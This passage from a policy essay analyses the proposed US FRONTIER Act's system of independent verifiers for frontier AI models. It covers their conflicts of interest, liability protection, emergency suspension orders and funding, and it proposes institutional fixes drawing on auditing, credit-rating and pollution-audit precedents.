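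But the bill's standard is loose, because it treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer refused to take a $1 million precaution that could halve the danger. An IVO with an optimistic forecast of the benefits would also pass more models than a sceptical one, without breaking any rule.

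Each developer would choose its own IVO. The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO but doesn't say who pays. Presumably the developer does. The bill requires no rotation and no waiting period before an assessor takes a job with a company it has assessed. A developer that disliked a report could hire a different IVO for the next one, although the first report would stay with the government. With about five possible clients, an IVO might have two, each paying $10 million a year, and would lose half its income if one left. The regulations on conflicts of interest could close some of these gaps, but the bill does not require them to.

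Revoking a licence could also be difficult, because if there were only three IVOs, closing one might leave developers unable to obtain the assessments the law requires. Prosecutors faced a similar problem in accounting. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large audit firms remained. In 2005 the Justice Department chose not to prosecute one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because it feared that KPMG would collapse too.

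The threat of revocation matters even more because the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only the seriously injured and the families of the dead could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection has a practical reason, since no small firm could insure itself against a disaster that costs billions of dollars. But the credit-rating agencies also had legal protection, which removed one of the few penalties for careless work.

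The licensing office may be weak as well. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism. The bill provides for the under secretary's appointment in a single line of its definitions and sets aside no money for licensing IVOs. Fees from large developers would pay only for the register of companies.

Congress would get some warning of these problems from the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, which does not answer to the Commerce Department. The office would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and what threatened their independence. It could recommend changes but not impose them. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any developer had to be assessed, so the early reports would contain little evidence about how IVOs behave under pressure from clients.

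### Emergency orders

When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the secretary can skip it but must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
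3. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, based on written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The time limits protect a developer from indefinite suspension by an official who favours its rival. They also put the government under time pressure. If the developer waited until the tenth day to ask for a hearing and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, so an official who sympathised with the developer could end the suspension by missing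 the deadline.

A hostile secretary could also abuse this power. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional claims, so the government could delay a release for about six weeks on weak evidence. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, which might discourage the worst abuses. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This would prevent agencies from issuing conflicting orders, but a company would need to influence only one office to avoid such an order.

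### Changing who chooses and pays the verifier

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

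The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much assigning auditors at random achieved without the other measures. It is still much stronger evidence than the history of credit ratings, because the researchers chose at random which factories came under the new system. But measuring smoke is far easier than judging whether an AI model could escape its developer's control, and repeat measurements would help less in AI if competent assessors often disagreed.

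Random assignment would have greater drawbacks in AI than in Gujarat. There would be few verifiers, and each might need months to understand a lab's systems. Assignments of perhaps three years would mean repeating that work less often, but every change would reveal the lab's secrets to another firm. Random assignment would also face opposition. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to rate mortgage-backed and similar securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never adopted the system.

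Pooled fees would be easier to introduce. The government could charge developers in proportion to their AI spending and pay the verifiers itself, so no verifier would lose income by displeasing a client. If five companies each spent $5 billion a year on AI, a charge of 0.2% would raise $50 million, enough for five assessments at $10 million each. The smallest developers would pay nothing. The government would have to decide what a good assessment should cost, and might pay too little to attract good people.

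Even when fees are pooled, an industry can gain influence by negotiating what it gets in return. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which aims to review their applications by set deadlines in exchange. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed the data. The finding is a reason to keep AI verification fees separate from any promise about review speed.

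### Expertise, job moves and access to officials

A government with its own technical staff can question what companies and verifiers tell it. Wei and colleagues recommended building expertise in government and civil society for this reason, and the vigilant incentive depends on that expertise. Sixty specialists at $500,000 each, including their equipment, would cost $30 million a year, less than 1% of the average yearly AI spending that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because the labs can pay several times a normal government salary. Every expert the government hires is one fewer for the verifiers, at least until more people train for the work.

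Such a body also needs lasting political support. Arthur Andersen's audits failed to stop frauds at Enron and other companies, which cost investors more than $300 billion according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the board, so it does not depend on yearly funding from Congress. Even so, in April 2025 a House committee approved a provision to abolish it, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*. The budget law that Congress passed that July did not include the provision.

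The audit board's history also shows why people propose cooling-off periods, which make staff wait before joining a company they have overseen. KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board's inspectors planned to examine. It used the lists to improve its paperwork before the inspections, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty, partly for this. The board's staff were already banned from taking confidential information, so a waiting period would have helped mainly by making the lists out of date before the employees joined KPMG.

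A year is a long time in AI, so a strict cooling-off period would discourage some of the best candidates from working for the government. Paying people during the wait would help. If 15 of the 60 specialists left each year and received $300,000 each, the payments would total $4.5 million a year. A narrower rule could bar people only from joining companies whose models they had assessed, which would leave most of the job market open. The rule should also apply to verifiers' staff, given how rating analysts treated their future employers.

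Officials hear mostly from the companies that can afford to attend every meeting. Governments can pay for someone to represent the public, as most American states do when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that state regulators allowed electricity companies lower profits where such an advocate existed. States that create advocates may already be less friendly to the companies, so the advocates may not have caused the whole difference.

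An equivalent office for AI could send engineers to standards committees and represent small developers, whose interests differ from those of both the leading labs and safety campaigners. Rules would take longer to write with more participants. The government would also have to choose whom to fund, and a group that claims to represent startups or the public may get most of its money from a large company.

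Publishing officials' contacts with lobbyists is much cheaper. The US Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who makes a private presentation on a pending rule to file a public summary, usually within two business days. Competitors and journalists can then answer the argument before the decision. A similar rule for AI standards would reveal when a company supported a strict test in public but asked officials to weaken it in private. The rule would not stop lobbying, some of which would move to dinners and informal calls. Companies would also need a way to report security flaws confidentially.

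### Rules that expire

Regular reviews can remove a test that no longer detects danger and mainly keeps newcomers out. An expiry date forces a review, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. But it also lets companies that want no rule get their way just by delaying the vote. The federal programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 when Congress did not renew it, even though the chemical industry had asked for renewal.

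Legislators could put expiry dates on the technical standards but not on the safety mandate. For example, a test for biological risk might expire after two years, while the duty to undergo an independent assessment stayed in force. If officials had not renewed or replaced the test by then, each verifier would have to choose one and defend its choice to the licensing office, and developers would still have to pass it.
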